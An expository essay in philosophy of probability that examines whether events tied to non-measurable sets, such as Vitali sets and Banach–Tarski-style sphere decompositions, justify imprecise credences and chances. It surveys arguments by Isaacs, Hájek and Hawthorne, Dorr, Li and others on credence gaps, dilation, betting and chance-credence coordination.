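# Non-measurable events as an argument for imprecise credences and chances

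## What is a non-measurable event?

Some sets of points are so irregular that no number can serve as their length, area or volume. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022), in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, argue that an event that depends on such a set cannot have a precise probability but can have an imprecise one, with different lower and upper values. The standard theory gives these events no probability, and they add that an imprecise probability is much better than none.

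"Probability" here can mean credence or chance. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition. On the standard view, it is a number from 0 to 1. A chance is the objective probability of an event, independent of what anyone believes. A fair coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads even if everyone watching expects tails. The same mathematics describes both, starting with a set of possible outcomes, such as all the points on the rim of a disc where a spinning pointer might stop. An event is a set of outcomes, so "the pointer stops in the northern half" is the set of points in that half. A probability function assigns numbers from 0 to 1 to events, and assigns 1 to the set of all outcomes.

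A probability function assigns values to the members of some family of sets of outcomes, which need not include every set. The standard theory requires only that if the family contains a set, it also contains the complement, and that if it contains several sets, it also contains their union. An event outside the family has no probability. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, calls this a credence gap when the function represents someone's credences.

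Within the family, probabilities satisfy finite additivity, which means that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Applying the rule repeatedly covers any finite number of non-overlapping events. Countable additivity extends it to an endless list of such events, one for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The standard theory does not extend the rule to collections too large to list, because it would then give the wrong total for the points on the rim. There are too many of them to list, and each has probability 0, but together they have probability 1.

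### A set on the rim of a spinner

Suppose the spinner is fair in the sense that any set of points on the rim is as probable as any rotated copy of it. Philosophers dispute whether this condition, called rotational symmetry, should hold for every set, but nobody doubts it for arcs. For example, the four quarters of the rim are rotated copies of one another, do not overlap, and together make up the whole rim, so each has probability 1/4.

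Reasoning of this kind leads to Lebesgue measure, the standard mathematical account of length. Pruss (2022) lists conditions that single it out as the probability function for a fair spinner. The function must be countably additive and rotationally symmetric. It must also assign a value to at least one arc that has nonzero length and is shorter than the full circle, and to every subset of any set with probability 0. Lebesgue measure is the minimal such function, meaning that any other agrees with it wherever Lebesgue measure has a value. Sets with a Lebesgue measure are called measurable, and they include every arc and every set that can be built from arcs by taking complements and countable unions.

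In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali found a set that is not measurable. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* sets out the construction on a circle. Each point on the rim has a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, so 0.5 is half a turn from the start. Two points belong to the same group if the distance between them is a rational fraction of a turn, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. For example, steps of 0.22, or 11/50 of a turn, lead from 0 to 0.22, 0.44, 0.66 and 0.88, then past the starting point to 0.10 and 0.32, and all these points are in one group. The point 0.7071…, half the square root of 2, is in a different group, which also contains 0.2071…, half a turn away. Every point on the rim belongs to exactly one group.

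We now pick one point from each group and call the set of chosen points V. This step uses the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-overlapping, non-empty sets there is a set with exactly one member from each. The axiom gives no method for finding the members, and nobody has one for these groups. Norton tries the obvious rules, but they fail because a group may have no smallest or largest member and, since it is infinite, has no middle one. Most mathematicians still accept the axiom, but there are consistent set theories without it in which every set of points on the rim is measurable.

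Suppose we rotate V by every rational fraction of a turn from 0 up to but not including 1. These copies cover the whole rim. For any point x, V contains a point v from x's group, and x lies a rational fraction of a turn beyond v, so x belongs to the copy rotated by that fraction. No two copies overlap. If x belonged to the copies rotated by q and by r, then turning x back by q and turning it back by r would both give points of V from x's group. V has only one point from each group, so these would be the same point and q would equal r.

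There are only countably many rational fractions, so the rim divides into a countable infinity of non-overlapping sets, each a rotated copy of V. Suppose V has probability p. By rotational symmetry every copy has probability p, and by countable additivity

1 = p + p + p + …

If p is 0, the right-hand side is 0. If p is positive, the right-hand side is infinite. No value of p works, so V is non-measurable.

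Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that other precise probability functions do have a value for such a set. One example gives probability 1 to every set that contains a particular point and 0 to every set that does not. This function is countably additive and has a value for every set of points, including V, but it describes a rigged spinner whose pointer always stops in the same place. Given the axiom of choice, no probability function can have a value for every set and be both countably additive and rotationally symmetric.

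### From the circle to the sphere

Countable additivity is the premise that a philosopher might most readily give up. Bruno de Finetti rejected it, and a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number shows why. All tickets have the same probability, so countable additivity yields the impossible sum above. Anyone who thinks such a lottery is possible will say that each ticket has probability 0 although some ticket is certain to win. The rotated copies of V are, in effect, the tickets of such a lottery.

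If we assume only finite additivity, V must have probability 0, because any n copies of V, each with probability p, have a total probability of np, which cannot exceed 1 however large n is. This leads to no contradiction because, as Li notes, some finitely additive functions agree with Lebesgue measure on all measurable sets, respect the symmetry and have a value for every other set. Li regards the dispute over countable additivity as unsettled. So if the circle were the only case, one could keep precise probabilities for everything by rejecting countable additivity, as de Finetti did.

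The sphere takes that option away. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, imagine a particle emitter at the centre of a hollow sphere, about to send out one particle in a random direction. Rotational symmetry now means that two sets of points on the surface are equally probable landing places if a rotation takes one to the other. They use a theorem from Robinson (1947), in *On the decomposition of spheres*: four non-overlapping sets A, B, C and D make up the entire surface, where B is a rotation of B∪C∪D and C is a rotation of A∪B∪C. (The sign ∪ stands for the union of sets.)

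Suppose all four have probabilities. By rotational symmetry one may replace P(B) with P(B∪C∪D), and P(C) with P(A∪B∪C). Then

P(A) + P(B) = P(A) + P(B∪C∪D) = 1

P(C) + P(D) = P(A∪B∪C) + P(D) = 1

and the four probabilities sum to 2. But A, B, C and D do not overlap and together they are the whole surface, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Only four sets come into it, and finite additivity is enough. Dougherty (1999), in *Solutions to congruences using sets with the property of Baire*, gets there by subtraction instead: if B is exactly as large as B∪C∪D, then C and D have size 0, and by the same reasoning from C so do A and B, which leaves nothing to cover the sphere.

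Rotating a set can turn it into itself plus two other sets. *Minimal Banach-Tarski decompositions* (Straffelini and Zambanini, 2025) gives a modern proof using an infinite family of rotations. Choose two rotations s and t that are independent, meaning that no sequence of s, t and their reverses s⁻¹ and t⁻¹ returns the whole sphere to its starting position unless some step in the sequence is next to its own reverse. Write each sequence as a word, with the latest step at the front, and delete any such cancelling neighbours. Let A be the words that begin with s, B those that begin with s⁻¹, C those that begin with t⁻¹ and D those that begin with t. Adding s to the front of a word in B cancels the s⁻¹, leaving a word that can begin with anything except s. Ignoring the empty word, this turns B into everything outside A, which is B∪C∪D. Adding t to the front of the words in C likewise produces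 everything outside D, which is A∪B∪C.

The empty word, which stands for no rotation, is left over. We put it in A and also move the words s⁻¹, s⁻¹s⁻¹, s⁻¹s⁻¹s⁻¹ and so on from B to A, and both equations then hold exactly. To sort points using these words, we group together the points that the rotations can carry to one another, use the axiom of choice to pick a starting point in each group, and put every other point in A, B, C or D according to the word that leads to it. Points on the axis of one of the rotations need extra care because several words lead to the same point. Rotations that share an axis commute, and Straffelini and Zambanini use this to choose one word for each point.

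The better-known version of the result is the Banach–Tarski theorem of 1924, which shows that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and form two balls of the original size just by moving and rotating the pieces. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski built on an earlier decomposition of the sphere by Felix Hausdorff. According to Straffelini and Zambanini, Banach and Tarski wanted to discredit the axiom of choice, but most mathematicians kept the axiom and accepted the theorem. Robinson showed that the minimum number of pieces is five for the ball, one of which can be a single point, and four for its surface.

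Thong applies the theorem directly to probability. A point is chosen at random from a cube, which contains a ball small enough that two such balls would fit in the cube. If every set had a probability, and moving or turning a set didn't change it, the ball would be twice as probable as itself, so its probability would be 0. A tiny cube inside the ball would then also have probability 0. Finitely many copies of the tiny cube fill the large one, so the large cube would have probability 0 too, but its probability should be 1.

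### Inner and outer measure

Even if a set has no measure, we can approximate its size using sets that do. The outer measure of a set E approximates its size from above, as the greatest lower bound of the measures of the measurable sets that contain E. The inner measure approximates it from below, as the least upper bound of the measures of the measurable sets that E contains. E is measurable if the two values agree, in which case that value is its measure, and non-measurable if they differ.

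For the Vitali set V the inner measure is 0. A measurable part of V with positive measure would have infinitely many non-overlapping rotated copies, all of equal measure, and they could not fit on the rim. The outer measure must be above 0, since otherwise V would be measurable, but its value depends on which points one picks. Every group has members in every arc, so one could pick all the points of V from an arc one ten-thousandth of a turn long, and V's outer measure would then be at most 0.0001. Goodsell and Nebel observe that each of Robinson's pieces has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, the maximum.

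The rim of a spinner also has sets with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Dorr's *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* uses one such set, which I will call X. The part of X in the western half of the rim still has inner measure 0. Its outer measure is 1/2, because if a measurable set of measure less than 1/2 covered it, that set and the eastern half would together cover X with measure less than 1. The set E consists of this part of X and a measurable quarter of the rim from the eastern half. The largest measurable part of E is the quarter, give or take sets of measure 0, so E has inner measure 0.25. Any measurable set that covers E must contain the quarter and have measure at least 1/2 in the western half, so E has outer measure 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

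Neither inner nor outer measure is a probability function, because neither is additive. The outer measures of Robinson's four pieces sum to 4 and their inner measures sum to 0, but a probability function's values for the pieces would have to sum to 1. Thong remarks that this lack of additivity allows both measures to have a value for every set. Both also respect the symmetry, since rotating a set changes neither its inner nor its outer measure.

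### Imprecise probability

The two values for E suggest an interval, [0.25, 0.75], which Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne propose to treat as the event's probability. Imprecise probabilities are a much older idea, and most of the reasons for them have nothing to do with non-measurable sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses how confident one should be that the world will be over four degrees warmer in 2080. If 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would not be. For many propositions, the evidence does not seem to favour any exact number over others close to it.

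An interval is a simple way to represent such a state of mind. Mahtani, for example, describes a person whose credence in a claim is the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The lower and upper values define the interval, and a precise credence is the special case in which they are equal.

The other common representation is a set of precise probability functions, which philosophers call a credal committee. Each function represents the opinions of one imaginary member, and the whole set represents the opinions of one real person. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. All members give red a probability of 1/3, but they disagree about blue and yellow, with values for each ranging from 0 to 2/3. The intervals for blue and yellow are therefore both [0, 2/3], but these intervals omit the fact that every member's probabilities for the two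 colors sum to 2/3.

The choice between the two representations matters a good deal for non-measurable events. Each member of a committee is a precise probability function, so the arguments about V and about Robinson's pieces apply to each member separately. A member that is countably additive and rotationally symmetric cannot assign V a value. A committee could instead have members that each assign some rotated copies a higher probability than others. Dorr cites a 1987 result by Enrique Ruspini, which implies that the members' values for E could then range over exactly the interval from its inner to its outer measure. The individual members would not be rotationally symmetric, however. In a passage that Thong quotes, Isaacs and colleagues reject the committee outright and write that the imprecise credences they defend are "nothing like sets of precise probabilities".

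## Why give such an event an imprecise probability rather than none?

Thong states the proposal of Isaacs and colleagues as a general rule. A measurable set keeps its ordinary probability, and a non-measurable set gets the interval from its inner measure to its outer measure (for example, E gets [0.25, 0.75]). Every event therefore has a probability, and a set and its rotated copies always get the same interval.

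The rule also avoids the contradiction that ruled out a precise probability for the Vitali set V. Some Vitali sets have outer measure 1, and the rule gives such a set and each of its rotated copies the interval [0, 1]. The lower values of all the copies add up to 0, and the upper values add up to infinity. Inner and outer measures require only that the probability of the whole rim, which is 1, lie between these two totals.

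Dorr takes the conclusion to be that imprecise credences are rationally permissible. This is weaker than the claim that rationality requires them, and it leaves open whether having no credence is permissible too. But Isaacs and colleagues also claim that an imprecise probability is "substantially better than no probability at all", so they need reasons against credence gaps.

The argument does not cover every non-measurable set. Li points out that one can extend Lebesgue measure to some of these sets and keep it rotationally symmetric, so they could have precise probabilities. The hard cases are sets like V, for which no such extension exists.

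### What a gap leaves out

Non-measurable sets differ in ways that matter to a gambler. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the pointer stops in E, and another pays $100 if it stops in a Vitali set whose points all lie on an arc one ten-thousandth of a turn long. Anyone would prefer the ticket on E. Interval probabilities explain this preference, because they make that ticket worth between $25 and $75 and the other worth at most one cent. If neither event has a probability, neither ticket has an expected value, and the gambler's credences don't distinguish them. In a passage that Thong quotes, Isaacs and colleagues object that orthodoxy loses these distinctions.

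A defender of gaps can explain the preference without intervals. The ticket on E pays whenever a ticket on the measurable quarter inside E would pay, so it is worth at least $25. The other ticket pays only if a ticket on the tiny arc would pay, so it is worth at most one cent. Both comparisons use only credences in measurable sets. This seems a good reply about betting, but it is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the gap view, which Goodsell and Nebel attribute to Bas van Fraassen. On that view, a non-measurable set is neither more likely than, less likely than, nor as likely as any other set. Someone who held it would prefer the ticket on E to the ticket on the quarter inside E, while denying that E is at least as likely as the quarter.

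Goodsell and Nebel find this denial hard to believe, since surely every set is at least as likely as any of its subsets. Forecasters, they add, take rain tomorrow to be at least as likely as heavy rain tomorrow without first asking whether either proposition is measurable. These points count against banning all comparisons, but they don't show that the comparisons should come from intervals. Goodsell and Nebel also think that the comparisons should not respect rotational symmetry.

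Isaacs and colleagues accept that nobody has to have an opinion on everything. But they argue that someone who wants to have a credence that the pointer will stop in some non-measurable set "should not be doomed to failure", and that a theory of rationality that guarantees her failure is too restrictive.

It is hard to imagine such a person, because nobody can list the points of V or describe them by a rule. Dorr gives an example modelled on those of Isaacs and colleagues. God has blessed some points on the rim of a spinner and connected the spinner to a lamp, which lights exactly when the pointer stops at a blessed point. The set of blessed points has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Someone who hears this and looks at the lamp will naturally wonder how confident to be that it will light, and every precise answer seems arbitrary.

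Dorr also says that if the disc were featureless, it would be unclear how anyone could think about one particular non-measurable set, and so how anyone could have even an imprecise credence about it. Dorr suggests that finite creatures may be unable to have an attitude to every proposition about where the pointer stops. If so, the complaint about failure supports intervals only for the sets that someone can pick out, by a blessing or in some other way.

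### How gaps spread

Isaacs and colleagues object that credence gaps would spread from strange propositions to ordinary ones. If a person has no credence that the pointer will stop in V, but is certain that a lamp lights exactly when it does, she can have no credence that the lamp will light either, because the two credences would have to be equal. They claim that the same happens even if she has only a "low but non-zero credence" in such a connection.

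Suppose her credence is 0.01 that the lamp is wired to a non-measurable set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. If it is not wired in this way, she thinks that it lights at random half the time. To find her overall credence that it will light, we multiply her credence in each hypothesis by the probability of a light under that hypothesis, and add the results. Using the lower and then the upper probability for the strange wiring gives

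lower credence = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.495

upper credence = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

Her credence that the lamp will light is therefore [0.495, 0.505]. This is very close to the 0.5 she would have had if the strange wiring had never occurred to her. The width of the interval, 0.01, is her credence in the wiring multiplied by the width of the set's own interval, so if the lamp might instead be wired to E, the result is [0.4975, 0.5025]. (The calculation assumes that her credence, given the wiring, should match the interval for the set, which Dorr disputes.)

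On the gap view the second product has no value, so the sum has none either. Any positive credence in the wiring, whether 0.01 or one in a billion, leaves her credence in a light undefined. The same could happen to almost any ordinary proposition, since one can imagine a non-measurable cause for almost anything. This is the strongest of the three complaints about gaps, because it concerns propositions in which everybody wants to have credences.

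### Why not a credal committee?

Isaacs and colleagues deny that even an interval as narrow as [0.495, 0.505] comes from a set of precise probability functions that differ slightly: "Precise probability functions—even en masse—can't do what needs doing."

But countably additive members can assign V a probability only if they break the rotational symmetry. The committee might still look fair as a whole, since for each member that favours one part of the rim it could include others that favour the rotated parts. Its intervals for V and for every rotated copy would then be the same. On the usual reading, however, a person believes whatever all the members of her committee agree on. Here they all agree that some set is more probable than one of its rotated copies, so she would be certain that the spinner is unfair without being able to say which way.

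Members that are allowed to break the symmetry may still not have a value for every set of points. Dorr reports that Isaacs and colleagues appeal to a theorem of Stanisław Ulam. It implies that, if the continuum hypothesis is true, no countably additive probability function gives every single point on the rim probability 0 and also has a value for every set of points. (The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line.) The theorem does not apply to members that are only finitely additive.

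Rejecting the committee leaves open what an imprecise credence is. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that having a lower credence of 0.25 and an upper credence of 0.75 in a proposition might amount to believing that it has those inner and outer probabilities. Dorr is not satisfied, and finds the available accounts so different that they may not be about the same thing.

Dorr considers an account, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern explored in 1991, that would nearly dissolve the dispute. On this account, a person's lower credence in a proposition is the least upper bound of her precise credences in propositions that entail it, and her upper credence is the greatest lower bound of her precise credences in propositions that it entails. Anyone who has a precise credence in one necessary truth and one impossibility therefore has a lower and an upper credence in every proposition. A person who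 follows Lebesgue measure would have the credence [0.25, 0.75] in E, even if she says she has none. Few defenders of imprecise credence accept this account, but if it were right, there would be no gaps to argue about, and the intervals would only restate what her precise credences already imply.

### Dilation and betting

Philosophers objected to imprecise credences well before non-measurable sets came into the discussion. Isaacs and colleagues hold that non-measurability provides answers to prominent critics and even reverses some of their arguments, so that imprecise credences are better than precise ones by the critics' own standards.

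Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) objects to a feature of imprecise credences called dilation, in which learning something makes a credence less precise. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim p is true, and your credence in it is [0, 1]. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, covers up its markings, and writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin and you see "p". You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so your credences in the two must be equal. A committee member whose credence in p was r keeps that credence, and changes their credence in heads from 1/2 to r. The members' credences in p ranged from 0 to 1, so your credence in heads has gone from 1/2 to [0, 1], as it also would have if you had seen "not p". White finds it implausible that you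 should know before looking that your credence in a fair coin's having landed heads will widen to [0, 1] whatever you see.

Dorr rejects the main argument for imprecision from non-measurable sets but finds Isaacs and colleagues' reply to White convincing. To see how non-measurability changes the case, let p be the claim that the pointer of a fair spinner has stopped in V, where V has outer measure 1. Once you see "p", any precise credence in heads would also be a precise credence that the pointer is in V. The face you saw is no evidence of where the pointer stopped, since a fair coin was equally likely to show it wherever that was. Rotational symmetry should still hold, then, and it rules out every precise value. That leaves an interval for heads or no credence at all. If it is bad to go from 1/2 to [0, 1], it is surely no better to go from 1/2 to nothing. This makes dilation preferable to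 a gap, but someone who gives up rotational symmetry can avoid both.

Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, starts from a case that seems to call for imprecision, in which a stranger is pulling odd objects out of a bag and you wonder whether the next one will be toothpaste. His objection to imprecise credences uses two bets on a hypothesis H, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to turn both down. A person with a precise credence never does, because bet A has a positive expected value if her credence in H is below 0.6, and bet B has one if it is above 0.4. If her credence is [0.1, 0.8], however, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so she seems free to decline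 each bet. Elga argues that no plausible account of how imprecise credences should guide choice solves this problem.

Now let H be the claim that the pointer will stop in a non-measurable set. A person with a gap is worse off than one with an interval, because neither bet has an expected value for her, or even a range of them. If the set lies within an arc one ten-thousandth of a turn long, the interval shows which bet to take, since bet A is worth at least $14.99 and bet B loses almost $10 on average. If the interval is [0, 1], it gives no more guidance than a gap would, and Elga can still demand a rule for choosing. So non-measurability does not answer his objection by itself. But it does make his remedy of precise credences harder to accept, since a precise credence for a set like V requires giving up countable additivity or rotational symmetry, and on the sphere giving up countable additivity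 is not enough.

### The case for gaps

Li argues only that imprecise credences are no more permissible or desirable than gaps, not that they are irrational. Li thinks the complaint that a person is "doomed to failure" overlooks how permissible features of a credence function can conflict. For example, it may be permissible to have credence 0.9 that a spinner's pointer will stop in the left half of the rim, or credence 0.9 that it will stop in the right half, but not both, since the two credences must sum to 1. Similarly, a person may have rotationally symmetric credences or a credence in V, but the axioms of probability don't allow both.

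So even if she may have this credence, it doesn't immediately follow that she may have it along with her others. This objection is less effective against Isaacs and colleagues' actual proposal. Nobody would revise probability theory to let someone have credence 0.9 in both halves, because that pair of credences doesn't express any sensible view. But it does seem sensible to think that the spinner is fair and that the pointer might stop in V, and intervals allow someone to think so. Li replies that we need independent reasons to change the axioms, and that wanting a credence in V is not one. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the lamp example, where everybody wants the credence at stake.

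Li objects that the lamp argument is circular. Let W be the claim that the lamp lights if and only if the pointer stops in V. The pointer stops in V exactly when W and "the lamp will light" are both true or both false. The standard theory requires anyone with credences in these two propositions to have credences in their combinations too, including the proposition that the pointer stops in V. Someone who wants to keep the symmetry must therefore have no credence in one of the two. Isaacs and colleagues assume that she has a credence in W and conclude that she has none in the lamp's lighting. Li recommends that she keep her credence in the lamp's lighting and have none in W, which is as non-measurable as the proposition about V.

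Li notes that people constantly ignore possibilities without ruling them out, so someone can leave W out without treating it as false. In machine learning, for example, an algorithm that looks for a rule to predict the lamp searches only some well-behaved class of rules, although the true one may lie outside it. Leaving W out works well if it is an idle thought that has just occurred to someone, but less well if she has a view about it. The standard theory never includes a proposition without its negation, so if she has no credence in W, she has none in "W is false" either, and cannot even think that W is very unlikely. Giving W credence 0 would preserve her credence in a light, but she would be treating W as certainly false although she regards it as possible. In Dorr's story, a perfectly reliable source has also told her how the lamp works, so leaving this out would mean having no credence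 in something she has excellent reason to believe.

Li uses an example to show that ignoring a hypothesis can be a mistake. A lamp lights when the pointer stops in the first eighth of the rim, but the investigator's family of sets is built only from the four quarters. Her best hypothesis is that the lamp lights when the pointer stops in the first quarter, and only half of its predictions of a light are correct. Li therefore has to explain why leaving out non-measurable sets is different, and offers two reasons.

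Nobody can test hypotheses about non-measurable events. Even if we could measure the pointer's position with infinite precision, we could not tell whether that point belongs to V, because all we know about V is that the axiom of choice guarantees such a set. So we could not predict when the lamp should light under W or check whether W had held on a given spin. Real instruments have limited precision and we use them finitely often, so the sets they can detect are presumably finite combinations of arcs, all of which are measurable. Li concedes that some non-measurable sets have explicit definitions if we add Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility to set theory, but doubts that such a definition makes a set explicit in any sense that matters to experiment.

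John Norton, whose *The Material Theory of Induction* also discusses Vitali's construction, takes the opposite view. Norton sees no positive reason to exclude non-measurable sets from an account of inductive inference, unless one restricts inference to things humans can construct, an attitude Norton calls "quite presumptuous". Li answers that a theory of inference is supposed to explain how evidence supports belief, so it can reasonably leave out propositions we can get no evidence about. Li adds that if the axiom of choice is not objectively true, non-measurable sets exist only in mathematical universes that people have made up, and Norton's view would then give human inventions too much importance. Norton does not support the interval proposal either, because Norton thinks that different subjects need different logics of induction and that imprecise probabilities hide where ordinary probability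 stops applying.

Li's other reason rests on a theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1970, not on what anyone can test. Solovay used the standard axioms of set theory but replaced the axiom of choice with a weaker one, dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices, one for each whole number, where each choice may depend on the one before. Vitali's construction needs more than this, because there are too many groups of points to list. Solovay proved that these weaker axioms have a model in which every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. (The proof assumes that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that its existence cannot be proved from the standard axioms.) Dependent choice is enough to prove most theorems of classical analysis, from which the basic theorems of probability and statistics follow. In Solovay's model, Lebesgue measure already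 gives every event on the rim a precise, rotationally symmetric probability.

Li argues that people who use probability need a continuous line with the familiar geometric properties, but do not need to decide which sets of points exist on it. Li borrows an image from Henri Poincaré, who saw a geometer's figures as instruments like chalk, whose whiteness should not be given importance. Li sees non-measurable sets as a by-product of one choice of instrument, but does not conclude that the axiom of choice is false.

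This explains well why statisticians lose nothing by ignoring non-measurable sets, and Isaacs and colleagues give no example from actual science in which ignoring them has led to a mistake. But it doesn't help someone who accepts the axiom of choice, believes what God has told her about the lamp, and has to decide whether to bet on it. She can't use Solovay's theorem to conclude that the blessed points form a measurable set, because she has been assured that they don't. She also can't dismiss the matter as untestable. She can't check God's account of the wiring, but if she trusts it, she can find out whether the pointer has stopped at a blessed point by looking at the lamp.

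## Should credence match an imprecise chance?

Isaacs and colleagues also argue from chance. As Dorr reconstructs the argument, there are some non-measurable sets for which the chance that a fair spinner lands in the set is imprecise, and it is rationally permissible for a person's credence to match that chance. If both claims are true, imprecise credences are sometimes permissible.

### From chance to credence

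David Lewis's Principal Principle states that a person's credence in an event, given a hypothesis about the event's chance, should equal that chance. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* quotes Lewis as writing that someone who knows that an event has a 50% chance will believe to degree 50% that it will occur, "almost no matter what he might or might not know as well". The exception is reliable news from the future, such as a report of how a coin landed.

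Lewis's principle covers only precise chances. But learning that an event has a lower chance of 0.49 and an upper chance of 0.51 should presumably affect your credence in much the same way as learning that its chance is 0.5. Isaacs and colleagues therefore consider a general principle that your lower credence should equal the lower chance and your upper credence should equal the upper chance. When the two chances are equal, this is Lewis's principle.

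Dorr finds imprecise chance easier to understand than imprecise credence. Fagin and Halpern's account, which derives a person's lower and upper credences from her precise ones, looks more plausible when applied to chances. It gives every proposition a lower and an upper value, whether or not anyone has thought about it, which is not a problem for an account of chances.

Another argument for imprecise chances does not involve non-measurable sets. On the best system analysis, the chances are the probabilities in whichever system of laws best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what actually happens. In *Imprecise Chance and the Best System Analysis*, Luke Fenton-Glynn argues that no way of measuring these virtues or trading them off is uniquely correct, so several systems tie for best. If they give an event different probabilities, its chance is imprecise. In *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence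 Coordination*, Fenton-Glynn also proposes a principle on which a rational person who knows that a chance is imprecise will have an imprecise credence.

Dorr takes a fair spinner to be one whose lower and upper chances of stopping in a set are the set's inner and outer measures. The set of points God blessed has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so the lamp's lower chance of lighting is 0 and its upper chance is 1. Someone who knows this and matches her credence to the chance has credence [0, 1] that the lamp will light.

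Isaacs and colleagues want to show only that imprecise credences are permissible, so they need only the premise that matching an imprecise chance is always permissible. They call the stronger general principle, which requires matching, "plausible in much the same way that the original principle is", but leave room for extreme permissivists, who think that rationality does not require even Lewis's original version. Their argument also needs cases in which one should have some credence that an event's chance is imprecise. Daniel Hoek, who thinks that every event has a precise chance, would deny that there are any. Dorr grants that there are, but argues that matching is sometimes irrational, which would rule out the general principle as well as the weaker premise.

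### Two spinners

Suppose God now has two spinners that look the same. On the ordinary spinner, the blessed points form an arc covering one third of the rim. On the strange spinner, they form a set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. God tosses a fair coin to decide which one to give you and doesn't tell you how it landed. You spin the pointer thirty times, and the lamp lights ten times.

Dorr thinks you should now be fairly confident that you have the ordinary spinner, because ten lights in thirty is its most likely result. You had no reason to be confident of this before you started.

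We can compare this with what matching requires, starting with a single spin. Your credence is 1/2 that you have the ordinary spinner, and it has a 1/3 chance of lighting the lamp. Your credence that you have the ordinary spinner and the lamp will light is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Your credence that you have the strange spinner and the lamp will light is between 1/2 × 0 = 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. If the lamp lights, your new credence that you have the ordinary spinner is the first of these credences divided by their sum:

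lower credence = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/2) = 1/4

upper credence = (1/6) / (1/6 + 0) = 1

If the lamp stays off, 1/3 replaces 1/6 in both lines, and your credence becomes [2/5, 1]. Your lower credence therefore falls from 1/2 whether or not the lamp comes on.

Now take a particular sequence of n spins in which the lamp stays off m times. The ordinary spinner gives this sequence a chance of 2^m/3^n, since each unlit spin contributes a factor of 2/3 and each lit spin a factor of 1/3. On the strange spinner, "lit" and "unlit" each have a lower chance of 0 and an upper chance of 1 on every spin, because the points that God did not bless also have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. Dorr proves that inner and outer measures multiply across spins, just as ordinary probabilities do for independent events. Every sequence, however long, therefore has a lower chance of 0 × 0 × … = 0 and an upper chance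 of 1 × 1 × … = 1. The same division as before gives

lower credence = 2^m / (2^m + 3^n)

upper credence = 1

Each further spin multiplies 3^n by 3 and 2^m by at most 2, so your lower credence falls whatever the lamp does. After the thirty spins, with m = 20, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

A precise credence gives a very different result. Suppose you treat the strange spinner's lamp as having an independent 1/2 chance of lighting on each spin. Your sequence then has probability 1/2^30 on the strange spinner and is between five and six times as probable on the ordinary one. Your credence that you have the ordinary spinner rises from 0.5 to about 0.85.

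Dorr needs two more premises to conclude that matching is irrational. The first is the updating rule that, after you learn some evidence, your lower and upper credences should be the ones you previously had conditional on it. The second is that if you have become more confident of something, your lower credence in it has not fallen. Together they imply that nothing you could see would make you more confident that you have the ordinary spinner.

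Isaacs and colleagues are sceptical of credal committees, but the calculation doesn't depend on them. Dorr uses inequalities for adding and multiplying lower and upper credences. These inequalities hold both for committees and on Peter Walley's account, which defines lower and upper credences through betting. The widening from 1/2 to almost the whole interval is a case of dilation. Dorr objects that your lower credence falls when it should rise, but does not share White's worry that you can predict the widening.

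### Ways to resist the result

Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne do not seem to have replied in print. In September 2025, the online philosophy archive PhilArchive listed Dorr, Thong, and Goodsell and Nebel among the works citing their paper, but nothing by Isaacs, Hájek or Hawthorne themselves. Dorr discusses several replies that they or others could make.

A popular objection in conversation is that Dorr has misunderstood what makes the strange spinner fair. Perhaps its lamp has the same probability p of lighting on every spin, independently of the other spins, and only the value of p is imprecise. The chance of "lit, then unlit" is then p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, whereas Dorr's reading gives it an upper chance of 1.

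Dorr answers that this reading breaks a symmetry that Isaacs and colleagues should want to keep. The first spin doesn't affect the second, so rotating only the set used for the second spin should leave the upper chance unchanged. Let V and W be non-overlapping sets with outer measure 1, where W is a rotated copy of V. The upper chance that the pointer stops in V and then outside V is 1/4. But V lies entirely outside W, so any probability function that gives V probability 1 also gives the points outside W probability 1. Rotating the second set from V to W therefore raises the upper chance to 1, since the pointer now has to stop in V and then outside W.

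God could also avoid the issue by giving you a different strange spinner for each spin. You would then have no reason to expect the same p every time, since for all you know, a point on the second spinner is blessed exactly when the matching point on the first is not.

Even if the new reading is right, you cannot learn from the spins that you have the ordinary spinner. However many spins are lit, some value of p fits the record at least as well as 1/3 does, so your lower credence can never rise above 1/2. After 29 spins with ten lit, the best-fitting value of p is 10/29, and your lower credence is about 0.498. This is a much milder problem than a fall to five in a billion.

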